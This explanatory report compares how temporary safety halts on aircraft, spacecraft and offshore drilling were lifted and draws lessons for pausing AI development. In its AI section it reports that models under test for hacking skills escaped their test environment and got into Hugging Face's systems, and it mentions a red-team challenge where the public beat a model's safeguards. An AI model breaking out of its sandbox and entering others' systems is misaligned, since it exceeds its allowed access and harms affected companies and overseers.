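# How temporary safety halts get lifted, and what that implies for AI development pauses

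## What is a temporary safety halt, and what has to be settled before it can end?

A temporary safety halt is a stop to an activity, ordered or voluntary, that somebody justifies by danger and describes as temporary. Some end within a year or two. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, and cleared it to fly again 20 months later, as FlightGlobal (2020) reported. Others last for decades. In the 1980s the International Whaling Commission cut commercial catch limits to zero and promised a full assessment by 1990, in *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*. The limits are still zero, though a few countries have opted out of them.

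A grounding is a temporary halt on all flights of one type of aircraft or spacecraft. A moratorium is a temporary halt on a whole kind of activity, such as deepwater drilling. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, the legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016) place a moratorium somewhere between consent and prohibition, since the activity may later be banned, resumed, or resumed under new limits.

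Scholars disagree about whether a moratorium can be open-ended. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021), a paper on proposals to halt heritable changes to human DNA, argues that a moratorium by definition needs a fixed term or an event that dissolves it, so an open-ended one "cannot hold". *A Pause or Moratorium for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area* (Singh, Jaeckel and Ardron, 2025) accepts that a moratorium can run indefinitely. The second view better describes practice, since the whaling halt has no end date and is still called a moratorium. But the first seems right as advice to people designing a halt, because if nobody has said what would end it, they can only hope it will be temporary.

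The name given to a halt is a poor guide to its terms. By August 2024, 32 states wanted to hold off on mining the international seabed. Singh and colleagues list 25 that asked for a "precautionary pause", six that asked for a "moratorium" and one, France, that asked for a ban. They judge that a pause and a moratorium would have largely the same effect.

### The five parts of a halt

Herzog and Parson hold that a moratorium's definition must specify its scope, its actors (who adopts it and who must obey it) and its termination conditions. To follow how halts end, it helps to distinguish five elements: a trigger, a scope, resumption criteria, a lifting authority and a default rule.

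The trigger is the event or worry that prompted the halt, and it suggests what has to be fixed before the halt can end. Investigators can often trace a crash to a faulty part or procedure, so they know roughly what to fix. General unease about a new technology is a much less specific guide, especially when the supporters of a halt are uneasy about different things. For example, the reasons people give for holding off seabed mining range from ignorance of deep-sea ecosystems to missing rules for sharing the profits. Singh and colleagues warn that the coalition supporting a halt to seabed mining could break up once some of those gaps close.

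The scope of a halt is which activities must stop and which may continue. People who agree on the need for a halt can still disagree widely about its scope. Herzog and Parson found 18 proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate modification of the climate to counter warming. All 18 covered large-scale use. The strictest would also stop even the smallest outdoor experiments, and a few were worded so vaguely that they could cover computer modelling. Some restricted research according to its purpose, which is hard to police.

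The resumption criteria are the conditions that must hold before the activity may restart. They need a section of their own, below.

The lifting authority is the person or body with the power to end the halt. It is often whoever imposed the halt, but there can be more than one. The FAA's order kept US airlines from flying the 737 MAX, and regulators elsewhere had to satisfy themselves separately that the plane was safe. Herzog and Parson point out that a group that halts its own work voluntarily usually has only moral pressure to hold its members to the halt, whereas an outside authority may control money or have legal power. A member of the group can in effect lift the halt for itself by going back to work.

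The remaining question is the default rule, or what happens if nobody acts. Ordinary legislation stays in force until a legislature repeals it. A sunset clause reverses this by giving a law an expiry date, at which it lapses either automatically or subject to a vote (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022, *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*). Some arrangements fall in between. Under a 2018 agreement, nine states and the European Union refrain from commercial fishing in the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean for 16 years, after which the halt renews automatically every five years unless any one party objects.

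A review date requires a halt to be reassessed but, unlike an expiry date, doesn't end it automatically. The whaling commission had to assess the effects of its decision by 1990 and consider other catch limits, but nothing in the text made the zero limits lapse if it failed to agree on new ones. At its 1998 meeting, the commission left the limits unchanged and moved the dates forward to the next season (International Whaling Commission, *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, 1998). Molloy and colleagues, who studied emergency laws on terrorism and COVID-19, conclude that sunset clauses, which set expiry dates, have also often failed to keep contentious measures temporary, partly because reviews before renewal were weak.

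### Dates, tests and judgements

Resumption criteria come in three basic kinds, and many halts mix them.

- A date. One whaling prohibition, separate from the zero catch limits, was to apply "until 24 October 1992 unless the Commission decides otherwise", in the wording of the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* (1989).
- A testable condition. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), airlines had to make specified corrections to each existing US-registered aircraft before it flew again.
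- A judgement by someone in authority. In 2008 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation (adding nutrients to the sea, usually so that plankton take up carbon dioxide) until there was an "adequate scientific basis" for it. Somebody has to decide what is adequate.

None of these is clearly best. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares possible conditions for easing an international cap on the computing power used to train AI. Two of its criteria apply to halts in general: accuracy, or whether a condition tracks the danger, and verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Conditions that do better on one tend to do worse on the other.

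An end date is easy to verify, but it can arrive before anyone has fixed the problem. Companies that expect a halt to expire can also use the time to prepare for rapid development afterwards. And a date alone doesn't settle what happens if circumstances change. For example, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a ban until 2050 on research that might create conscious machines. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), a policy paper that discusses the idea, notes that someone would still have to work out what could justify ending the ban early or extending it.

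Tests can be more accurate, but people with money at stake will try to pass the test rather than reduce the danger it is meant to measure. Finke adds that opponents of resumption can manipulate the outcome too. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone could cause an accident. Even if nobody manipulates a test, it may be too easy to pass. He cites an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

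Ending a halt by judgement can take account of anything that a date or a test leaves out, but the end then depends on who is judging and how cautious they are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours a long global halt on advanced AI that could end once humanity has "justified confidence" that further development will not cause catastrophe. Such a halt would last until the people deciding were convinced, and reasonable people could stay unconvinced for decades.

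A halt can also start without criteria, with someone assigned to write them. Finke favours this for AI, arguing that nobody can yet specify adequate safety precisely. The risk is that the parties never agree on them. Singh and colleagues say the terms must at least be specific enough for people to determine whether and when they can lift the halt, which seems hard to dispute.

### The ways a halt can end

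There are seven outcomes to keep apart, although one halt can go through several of them in turn.

- Full lift: the activity resumes under the old rules.
- Conditional lift: the activity resumes, but new rules, limits or inspections stay in place.
- Staged lift: parts of the activity resume at different times, or a limit rises step by step.
- Lapse: the halt reaches its end date and nobody renews it.
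- Extension: the promised end passes and the halt continues. Strictly speaking this is not an ending, but it is a common answer to the question of what happened next.
- Permanent ban: the authorities drop the claim that the stop is temporary.
- Abandonment: the owner gives up the activity while the halt is still in force, for instance by scrapping the aircraft or closing the plant.

A ratchet occurs when people extend or widen a temporary restriction, or make it permanent, and it becomes hard to reverse. A conditional lift can be slightly ratchet-like, because the activity resumes under conditions that did not apply before the halt.

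Even the length of a halt depends on these distinctions. The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months if it is counted as ending on 18 November 2020, when the FAA rescinded its order. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency issued a directive the same day requiring corrections to the existing aircraft. Airlines also had to retrain their pilots and carry out maintenance, so the grounding ended legally before it ended in practice.

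### What can be halted in AI

An AI model gets its abilities from a training run, the computation that produces or improves it. Frontier models are among the most capable at a given time. Much current training uses reinforcement learning, which The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes as trial and error with rewards for desired outcomes. A developer usually uses a new model internally before releasing it to customers. The developer can halt the training run, the internal use or the release while the others continue.

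In July 2026, models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code and models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It lifted this halt in stages, reviewing the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that earlier in August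 the company had also slowed the release of a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI therefore paused only part of its training, and the two-week figure does not cover everything it stopped.

This was a lab-initiated pause, one that a developer imposes on its own training, internal use or release. OpenAI chose the scope, wrote the criteria and kept the power to lift the halt. For the largest run, it said it needed more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended and responds to human oversight. OpenAI decides how much evidence is enough, and another company can judge similar risks differently. That same August, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had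 called for a global pause. The two positions are compatible, since a global pause would also bind its competitors, but they show how much a company's position on pausing can depend on who else has to stop.

A regulator-imposed pause is one that a public authority orders a developer or operator to observe. The authority can normally enforce it only within its own borders, so it can take a chatbot off the market in one country while the same model stays available elsewhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a short pause by the United States alone could work, because most frontier development happens there, but that a long one would need global enforcement. Scope is also a problem. A cap on the computing power of training runs is relatively easy to define, but Finke points out that it would not stop progress, because developers would still find better training data and algorithms.

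### How far the past cases can be trusted

The past cases compared here come from aviation and spaceflight, oil drilling and nuclear power, biological research and drug trials, and a few long-running international moratoria. In each case, someone imposed a halt that they justified by danger and presented as temporary, and there is enough of a record to show what happened next. Herzog and Parson chose their twelve cases by similar criteria, including only moratoria that took effect since roughly the middle of the twentieth century and had attracted significant debate and an adequate literature. At least one of the twelve, a freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica, was not a safety halt.

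A filter like this favours famous halts. Scholars rarely write about an inspector who stops a production line on Monday and lets it restart on Thursday. The typical halt is therefore probably shorter and duller than the ones in the literature, and ends with less argument. Some collections are even more selective. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* gathers cases in which people held back from a valuable technology because of harm to others, so it cannot show how often people in that position went ahead.

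There is no better dataset, either. When Herzog and Parson wrote, no earlier study of moratoria had drawn on more than two cases. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) found similarly little empirical work on temporary laws. The cases can show how a criterion or a default rule worked in a particular halt, but they are not enough to estimate the odds that the next halt will end in two years, or at all.

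## How did grounded aircraft and spacecraft return to service?

Aviation probably has the most settled routine for ending a temporary halt. The manufacturer designs a fix, a regulator decides whether it is good enough, and each aircraft flies again once mechanics have applied it. People still argue about the regulator's decisions, but there is seldom much doubt about who can end the grounding. The process in spaceflight has been looser. NASA both ran the Space Shuttle and decided when it was safe to fly, so outsiders with doubts could not stop a launch.

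### How a grounding works in law

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX with an emergency order, which US law lets the agency's head, the Administrator, issue with immediate effect. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), let planes already in the air finish their flights but not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers, such as to a repair base, and could issue experimental certificates for Boeing to test design changes. The order had no end date and was to stay in force until the Administrator decided that an emergency no longer required it. Lifting the halt therefore depended on the Administrator's judgement, and the halt would continue by default. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

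The other common tool is an airworthiness directive, a binding rule about an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. Many directives let planes keep flying until their owners finish the required work. A directive grounds aircraft when it requires the work before any further flight. In urgent cases the FAA sends an emergency directive straight to the owners it knows of. According to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*, this binds only the people who receive it until the agency publishes it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, a directive still applies if owners have modified the part it covers. According to SKYbrary's *Airworthiness Directive*, owners can ask the FAA to approve a different way of dealing with the danger.

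The holder of the type certificate, the official approval of the design, is responsible for designing the fix. The holder is normally the manufacturer, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* lists developing the design changes among the holder's duties. The company with the most to gain from ending a grounding therefore usually writes the first draft of the criteria for lifting it. This conflict of interest is hard to avoid because the manufacturer has the drawings, the test data and the engineers. The main protection is that the regulator has to approve the result.

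A complicated grounding runs roughly like this:

1. The regulator stops flights, by order or by directive.
2. Investigators and the manufacturer work out what failed, if they can.
3. The manufacturer proposes a fix and tests it.
4. The regulator reviews the evidence, often runs tests of its own, and approves the fix.
5. The regulator issues a directive that lists what each aircraft needs, and airlines do the work.

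Sometimes the regulator skips the last directive. If the grounding directive bans flight until owners have applied an FAA-approved method, each plane can fly again once the FAA has approved a method and the owner has applied it.

### The 737 MAX in the United States

In both 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing it down. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, without having established that the accidents had the same cause. Wreckage and satellite tracking data showed similarities between the flights, and the FAA's order cited only the possibility of a shared cause.

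Boeing at first hoped a software update would be enough, but the list of things to fix grew. The FAA, Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and review panels eventually identified seven safety issues, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Boeing redesigned the software to use both of the plane's flight control computers at the same time. In November 2019 the FAA finished its first tests of how the new design handled failures, and it finished the last ones in August 2020. In between, pilots from four airlines took part in crew workload tests, and the FAA and Boeing made a series of certification flights. In September 2020 auditors finished checking how Boeing had developed the software. At the end of that month FAA Administrator Steve Dickson took the proposed pilot training and then flew the plane for two hours.

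The agency also consulted the public. It published a draft of the directive in August 2020 and a draft of the training requirements later, and took comments on both. It approved the new design on 17 November and issued the final directive the next day. For each existing aircraft, airlines had to:

- install flight control software that compares both sensors, lets MCAS act only once each time the nose rises too far, and leaves pilots able to overpower it;
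- install display software that warns pilots when the two sensors disagree;
- reroute wiring to the horizontal stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail, to reduce the risk that a short circuit would move it;
- add new emergency procedures to the flight manual;
- test the sensors and make a flight without passengers.

Pilots also had to train in a full flight simulator. Boeing had sold the MAX partly on the promise that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training.

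The ban ended at different times for different aircraft. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) lifted it immediately for newly certificated planes and for foreign-registered planes in US airspace. For existing US planes, the ban ended only when the agency published the directive, which prohibited flying an unmodified aircraft, so there was no gap in which an airline could legally fly the old design.

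Several groups of outsiders checked the work. A technical advisory board included experts from NASA, the Air Force, a government transport research centre and the FAA, none of whom had worked on the original approval of the MAX. Nine foreign authorities, including China's and the European Union's, took part in a separate review of how the FAA had approved the flight control system. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe joined the FAA in evaluating the training. The FAA says it dealt with all of the advisory board's return-to-service recommendations before lifting the order. The reviewers could embarrass the FAA but not overrule it, because the power to lift the US grounding stayed with Dickson.

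Dickson said he had "100 percent confidence" in the aircraft. Flying (2020) reported that some of the victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader disagreed, citing what they saw as the FAA's closeness to Boeing. Their complaint had some merit, since the FAA had also approved the original design. But the outside reviews, public comments and 20 months of testing made the process much more open than it is for most groundings.

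The grounding was also expensive. Levin (2020) called it the longest of a jetliner in US history and noted that Boeing's shares had lost half their value since the second crash. The COVID-19 pandemic, which stopped most air travel in 2020, must account for part of that loss. The pandemic also left airlines in less of a hurry to get the planes back.

One restriction on the 737 MAX outlasted the grounding by five years and eight months. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had long let Boeing staff issue these certificates on its behalf, but for the MAX it took the job back and had its own inspectors review each new plane. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, which made it possible to compare the results. After eight months the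 FAA found similar production quality whichever of them had done the inspecting, and it returned the task to Boeing from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The restriction could easily have become permanent if nobody had been willing to take responsibility for relaxing it, but the alternate weeks gave the agency evidence to justify lifting it.

### Europe and China set their own terms

The FAA briefed foreign authorities in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) on the day it lifted its grounding order. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA said regulators around the world had indicated that the changes would make them confident enough to approve the MAX themselves.

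The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had announced its own conditions in 2019. It would review Boeing's changes itself rather than rely on the FAA, review the flight controls more broadly, and require a sufficient understanding of both accidents and adequate pilot training. It made its own test flights in September 2020 and cleared the plane on 27 January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA.

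Boeing's package of changes was largely the same in the US and Europe, but EASA added some terms. It allowed pilots to pull a circuit breaker to stop the control column from shaking violently when a stall warning was false. It also temporarily barred the MAX from some high-precision landing approaches. These differences were modest for so much extra work, and the European review probably mattered more as a check on the FAA than for the rules it added.

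China was the first major country to ground the MAX, on 11 March 2019. On 2 December 2021, nearly 33 months later, its regulator issued a directive setting out the conditions for return, but no Chinese airline carried passengers on the plane again until January 2023. For Chinese passengers, the grounding lasted almost four years, more than twice as long as the figure usually given. China's aviation authority had taken part in the FAA's technical review, so it can't have lacked information about the problem. Pandemic travel restrictions had reduced demand in China, and trade relations with the United States were poor, so it's hard to say how much of the delay was about safety.

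### Three shorter groundings

Other US groundings have been much shorter, partly because inspectors could check each plane for a specific kind of damage or engineers could make a failure survivable without knowing its cause.

On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 taking off from Chicago lost an engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing. The plane crashed, killing 273 people. The FAA first ordered inspections. When inspectors found more damaged pylons, it suspended the DC-10's type certificate on 6 June. It restored the certificate on 13 July, 37 days later.

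Investigators had found by then that the airline's mechanics had been using a forklift to remove the engine and pylon as one unit, which could crack the pylon. The FAA stopped the practice and required regular pylon inspections. It set the conditions for return and judged whether they had been met, while McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, supplied much of the engineering. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but does not regulate airlines, published its final report that December. The planes had returned to service about five months earlier, well after investigators had worked out how the crash happened.

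European regulators let their own DC-10s fly again weeks before the FAA did, and the FAA kept those planes out of US airspace. In 1981 a US appeals court ruled that the ban was unlawful, because international aviation law requires countries to recognise foreign airworthiness certificates that meet minimum standards. The ruling helps explain why, when the MAX grounding ended, the FAA said it would use the same international rules to restrict foreign MAX planes whose home regulators did not require the new design or something equally safe.

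The Boeing 787 is the clearest case of a successful return without a known root cause. In January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire on a 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later smoke from another battery forced a 787 in Japan to make an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the 787 on 16 January with an emergency directive that required owners to change the battery system using a method the agency approved.

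Nobody could establish why the batteries had short-circuited, so Boeing designed a fix that did not depend on knowing the cause. It added insulation between the battery's cells, changed the charger and enclosed the battery in a steel box with a pipe to carry smoke and gas out of the plane. The FAA approved the test plan in March and the design on 19 April, then issued a new directive a week later. The grounding had lasted about 100 days. Airlines had to fit the new hardware, but the agency placed no lasting limits on where the plane could fly. In their final reports in 2014, US investigators blamed a short circuit inside a cell in the Boston case, but neither they nor their Japanese counterparts could identify the root cause of the battery failures.

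In January 2014 a battery cell overheated on another 787, parked in Tokyo, and the damage stayed inside the box around the battery. The fix worked even though the cause was evidently still there. Containing a failure without removing its cause only makes sense where engineers can list the ways the failure might do harm and block all of them. A battery fire in a small compartment is a nearly ideal case for this approach.

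The shortest of these groundings followed an accident on 5 January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX shortly after take-off. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an extra exit. The FAA grounded 171 planes the next day. Boeing drafted inspection instructions, and the agency asked for results from 40 planes before it would approve them. The FAA approved the instructions on 24 January, and Alaska Airlines was flying the 737-9 again two days later. Investigators reported in early February that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing.

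Mechanics could check a 737-9 for missing bolts within hours, and airlines got their planes back in less than three weeks. Inspecting those planes couldn't reveal how a factory had delivered one with bolts missing, which was the harder problem. When the FAA cleared the 737-9, it also barred Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, which in practice capped output at 38 planes a month. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, 21 months after clearing the plane.

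### How the MD-11 grounding ended for each operator

In November 2025 an engine and its pylon again came off a plane during take-off, this time a UPS cargo jet leaving Louisville, Kentucky. The jet was an MD-11, a model descended from the DC-10. The crash killed three pilots and 12 people on the ground, according to AM 590 The Answer's *The MD-11 cargo planes involved in last fall's deadly UPS crash* (2026).

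The FAA grounded the MD-11 on 8 November, four days after the crash. Six days later it added the DC-10 and the MD-10, a modernised DC-10, because their engine mounts have a similar design. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) put the number of affected US-registered planes at 167. Owners could not fly a plane until they had inspected it and made any necessary repairs "using a method approved by" a named FAA manager. The cause was still under investigation, and the FAA called the directive an interim action.

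The FAA was stricter than it had been with the MAX in one respect. Owners needed special approval even to fly an empty plane to a repair base, and the agency apparently gave none. FedEx, the largest remaining operator, had planes parked in 16 places, including Singapore, Tokyo and Honolulu. It planned to send technicians to remove the pylons on site and ship them to Indianapolis and Memphis for repair, according to FreightWaves' *FedEx's MD-11 comeback to start with short cargo flight to Miami*.

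Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, developed the fix with a lot of help from FedEx. The airline supplied detailed maintenance records and sent staff to work with Boeing in Seattle for months. Investigators were focusing on cracks around a bearing that helps hold the pylon to the wing. Boeing's engineers concluded that the whole assembly would be safe if they could stop the bearing from fracturing, so they removed a lubrication groove that had concentrated stress and thickened the outer ring. FedEx is to replace the bearing every 4,000 flights and inspect it every 450. FreightWaves reported that before the crash, Boeing had advised inspecting the part visually every 72 months.

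There were reasons to be wary of a fix from Boeing. According to the NTSB, Boeing had told airlines in 2011 about four earlier failures of the bearing assembly, on three planes, and had judged that a failure would not endanger a flight. *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs* (Lee, 2026) reported that after the crash, UPS found the bearing's outer ring shifting out of place on three of its 26 other MD-11s. FedEx gave a more reassuring account of its own planes, saying it had removed 16 bearings and found one beginning to separate, with no cracks. Its planes had made up to 24,000 flights without visible trouble, but it still agreed to replace the bearings at a sixth of that number.

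The FAA approved Boeing's method in May 2026, and FedEx resumed commercial MD-11 flights on 10 May, from Memphis to Los Angeles and Miami, after a six-month grounding (Kulisch, *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*). The NTSB had not finished investigating the crash and had scheduled a two-day hearing for the following week.

The decision was much less public than the one on the 737 MAX. The FAA did not discuss its progress while it reviewed the fix. Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reported that the agency afterwards gave a one-sentence statement and referred further questions to Boeing and the airlines, and that Boeing sent the instructions directly to operators. This was legally straightforward because the directive already said that an approved method would be enough. But outsiders could learn little about what the FAA had accepted or why.

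People disagreed about whether the MD-11's return to service was too fast or too slow. In April, Kentucky congressman Morgan McGarvey had urged the FAA to ground the plane permanently, citing its structural problems and declining use, in a letter published by his office. A lawyer for victims' families hoped the FAA would check the fix thoroughly. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for both the NTSB and the FAA, was surprised that the return had taken so long, because investigators had found the likely problem quickly. He told reporters he was confident the fix would work, according to AM 590 The Answer.

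The halt had very different endings for different owners:

- **UPS** never used the fix. It finished retiring its MD-11s before the end of 2025, less than two months after the crash, and took an after-tax charge of $137 million, according to UPS (2026).
- **FedEx** brought its planes back in stages. About two months after the approval it had four flying and had retired five others, AirlineGeeks' *FedEx* (2026) reported. It had returned most of its 29 MD-11s to service by 30 September and plans to retire them by 2032, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026).
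- **Western Global**, a small Florida cargo airline, had one of its 14 MD-11s flying in late May, while the other 13 stayed inactive, according to ch-aviation (2026), an airline data service. It had started furloughing pilots within weeks of the crash, expecting the grounding to last for an "undeterminable period", as Bloomberg Government's *MD-11 Grounding After Crash May Linger on 'Invasive' Checks* (2025) reported.
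- **The owners of DC-10s and MD-10s** included a firefighting company with four tanker planes and the charity Orbis, which runs an eye hospital in an MD-10. ch-aviation (2026) listed five such owners. In January, Orbis' *Statement on FAA Directive for MD-10 Aircraft* (2025) warned that the restrictions would last longer than the charity had expected. The approval that the FAA announced in May was for MD-11s.

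Commercial reasons seem to explain most of these differences. UPS and FedEx faced the same directive and the same uncertainty. But FedEx had already decided in 2025 to keep its MD-11s until 2032 because it needed the capacity, and losing them cost it $175 million in the quarter that included the peak shipping season. A grounding gives every owner a reason to ask whether an old aircraft is still worth repairing, and some will decide that it isn't. If a halt ends because owners give up the activity, the regulator may never have to decide whether they could safely resume it.

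In late November 2026 a FedEx MD-11 overran a runway in Miami, and the NTSB is investigating. An overrun is a different kind of accident from the loss of an engine, so it is not by itself evidence that the FAA lifted the grounding too early.

### The Comet, which returned with the cause unknown

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, shows how badly a return to service can go when engineers are guessing at the cause of a crash. On 10 January 1954, a Comet operated by the British airline BOAC broke up over the Mediterranean near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped flying its Comets the next day.

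Much of the wreckage was on the seabed, and investigators did not yet know what had happened. A committee led by a BOAC engineer, with members from de Havilland and the government, reviewed the possible causes and thought fire was the most likely. De Havilland made about 60 modifications, meant to address every cause the committee considered plausible. Britain's air safety authorities advised that flights could resume, and the minister responsible for aviation agreed. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March, ten weeks after the halt began.

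On 8 April, 16 days later, another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21 people. BOAC grounded its Comets again, and within days the government withdrew the plane's certificate of airworthiness.

Engineers at the government's research centre in Farnborough then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate a long series of flights. The cabin eventually split because repeated pressurisation had weakened the metal until it cracked. The modifications had not addressed this problem. The original Comet never returned to passenger service. A redesigned version, the Comet 4, began carrying passengers in October 1958, four and a half years after the second grounding.

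It can be reasonable to lift a grounding before the root cause is known, as the 787 shows. Boeing did not know why the plane's batteries failed, but it knew what would happen after a failure and could test whether a steel box contained it. The Comet committee did not know even which part of the plane had failed. It based its modifications on guesses about the cause, and none of those guesses was right. The MD-11 falls between these two cases. Investigators had found the broken parts, but they had not finished working out why those parts broke or why earlier warnings had not led to stronger action.

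Commercial pressure probably contributed to the decision to return the Comet to service. The plane gave Britain a lead over American manufacturers, and BOAC was losing money while its Comets stood idle. But the people who approved the return were not obviously reckless. They had listed many possible causes and tried to deal with all of them, which must have felt thorough at the time.

### The Space Shuttle, which returned with known gaps

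NASA twice grounded the Space Shuttle for long periods, each time after an accident that killed all seven astronauts on board. The first grounding followed the loss of Challenger in January 1986. A commission appointed by President Reagan traced the accident to a booster rocket seal that had failed in cold weather. Its nine recommendations included redesigning the joint that held the seal and having independent experts oversee the work. NASA redesigned the joint, and a panel from the National Research Council, an independent scientific body, reviewed the new design, but the decision to launch remained with NASA.

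Shuttles flew again in September 1988, after 32 months, but Reagan had decided that they should no longer launch ordinary commercial satellites. The new joint worked, and NASA did not lose another crew until February 2003, when a different fault destroyed Columbia. A piece of insulating foam had fallen from the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing, which let in hot gas when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

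This time the criteria for resuming flights were unusually explicit. The board that investigated the accident made 29 recommendations in August 2003 and specified 15 that NASA should meet before flying again. NASA set up an independent task group, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to check whether NASA had met them. Separate groups of outsiders therefore wrote the criteria and assessed NASA's progress, which on paper was a stronger arrangement than the one for most airliners.

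In June 2005 the task group reported that NASA had not fully met three of the 15:

- stopping the fuel tank from shedding debris;
- making the shuttle better able to survive an impact;
- giving astronauts a reliable way to inspect and repair damage in orbit.

These recommendations were the most directly related to how Columbia was lost. But the group's job was to assess compliance, and it had no authority to decide whether the shuttle was safe to launch. Several members thought the remaining conditions were too demanding to meet in full, but that NASA had still made the shuttle considerably safer. Seven members later published sharp criticism of how NASA's managers had handled the work.

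NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, chose to go ahead, and Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, almost 30 months after the accident. Cameras showed a piece of foam weighing about 0.4 kg coming off the tank, but it missed the shuttle. The next day NASA suspended further flights, and no shuttle flew for almost another year.

One partly convincing defence of the 2005 launch is that only a real flight could show how the redesigned tank would behave. A failed test was more survivable than it had been in 2003 because NASA had added cameras and in-orbit inspections, and the crew could have waited for rescue on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been too damaged to return. But a large enough piece of foam striking the wrong place could still have destroyed the shuttle, and NASA had been told plainly that it had not solved the foam problem.

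Before the next launch, in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying until engineers had redesigned another foam-covered part of the tank. They accepted that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Griffin overruled them, arguing that further delays would make it harder to finish the station before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010, and the flight went well.

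NASA kept the in-orbit inspections and prepared a rescue option for every later crew. President George W. Bush had decided in January 2004 to retire the shuttle once the space station was complete, and the last shuttle flight landed in July 2011.

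## How did halts on oil drilling and nuclear power end?

An aircraft grounding usually covers one design, so engineers can look for a shared fault and fix it. Energy halts often cover rigs or reactors that differ from each other and belong to companies uninvolved in the accident, so the fix is less obvious. Courts and local politicians also often have a say in when work restarts. Some energy halts have lasted for decades, such as California's 1976 halt on new nuclear plants, and others have become permanent, such as some fracking bans. Most of the halts below did end, at least at some sites, but work often resumed well after they were officially lifted.

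### The 2010 drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. The blowout killed 11 workers and released more than 200 million gallons of oil (Banerjee, 2011). On 27 May, with the well still leaking, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced a halt on drilling new deepwater wells until a presidential commission had completed a six-month review. His formal order the next day simply suspended drilling for six months. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Issues Directive to Guide Safe, Six-Month Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010), the halt would also give the government time to introduce new safety requirements. Companies could keep producing oil from existing deepwater wells.

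The moratorium covered drilling in water deeper than 500 feet and stopped work on 33 rigs in the Gulf, according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, part of the commission's archived report. Companies that served the rigs, led by Hornbeck Offshore Services, sued in June, and federal judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on the 22nd.

Both sides compared the rigs to aircraft. Feldman (2010), in *Order and Reasons*, asked whether all airplanes were a danger because one was. He found that the government had not justified a "blanket, generic, indeed punitive" moratorium (quoted by the plaintiffs' law firm, Venable, 2010). David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, argued that if a 747 crashed, it would be reasonable to ground the fleet until the cause was found (Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*). Feldman had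 a point, because the 33 rigs did not share a design as 747s do. But a blowout at any of them would have raised the same problem, because BP took almost three months to stop the flow from its well and nobody had shown that another company could do it faster.

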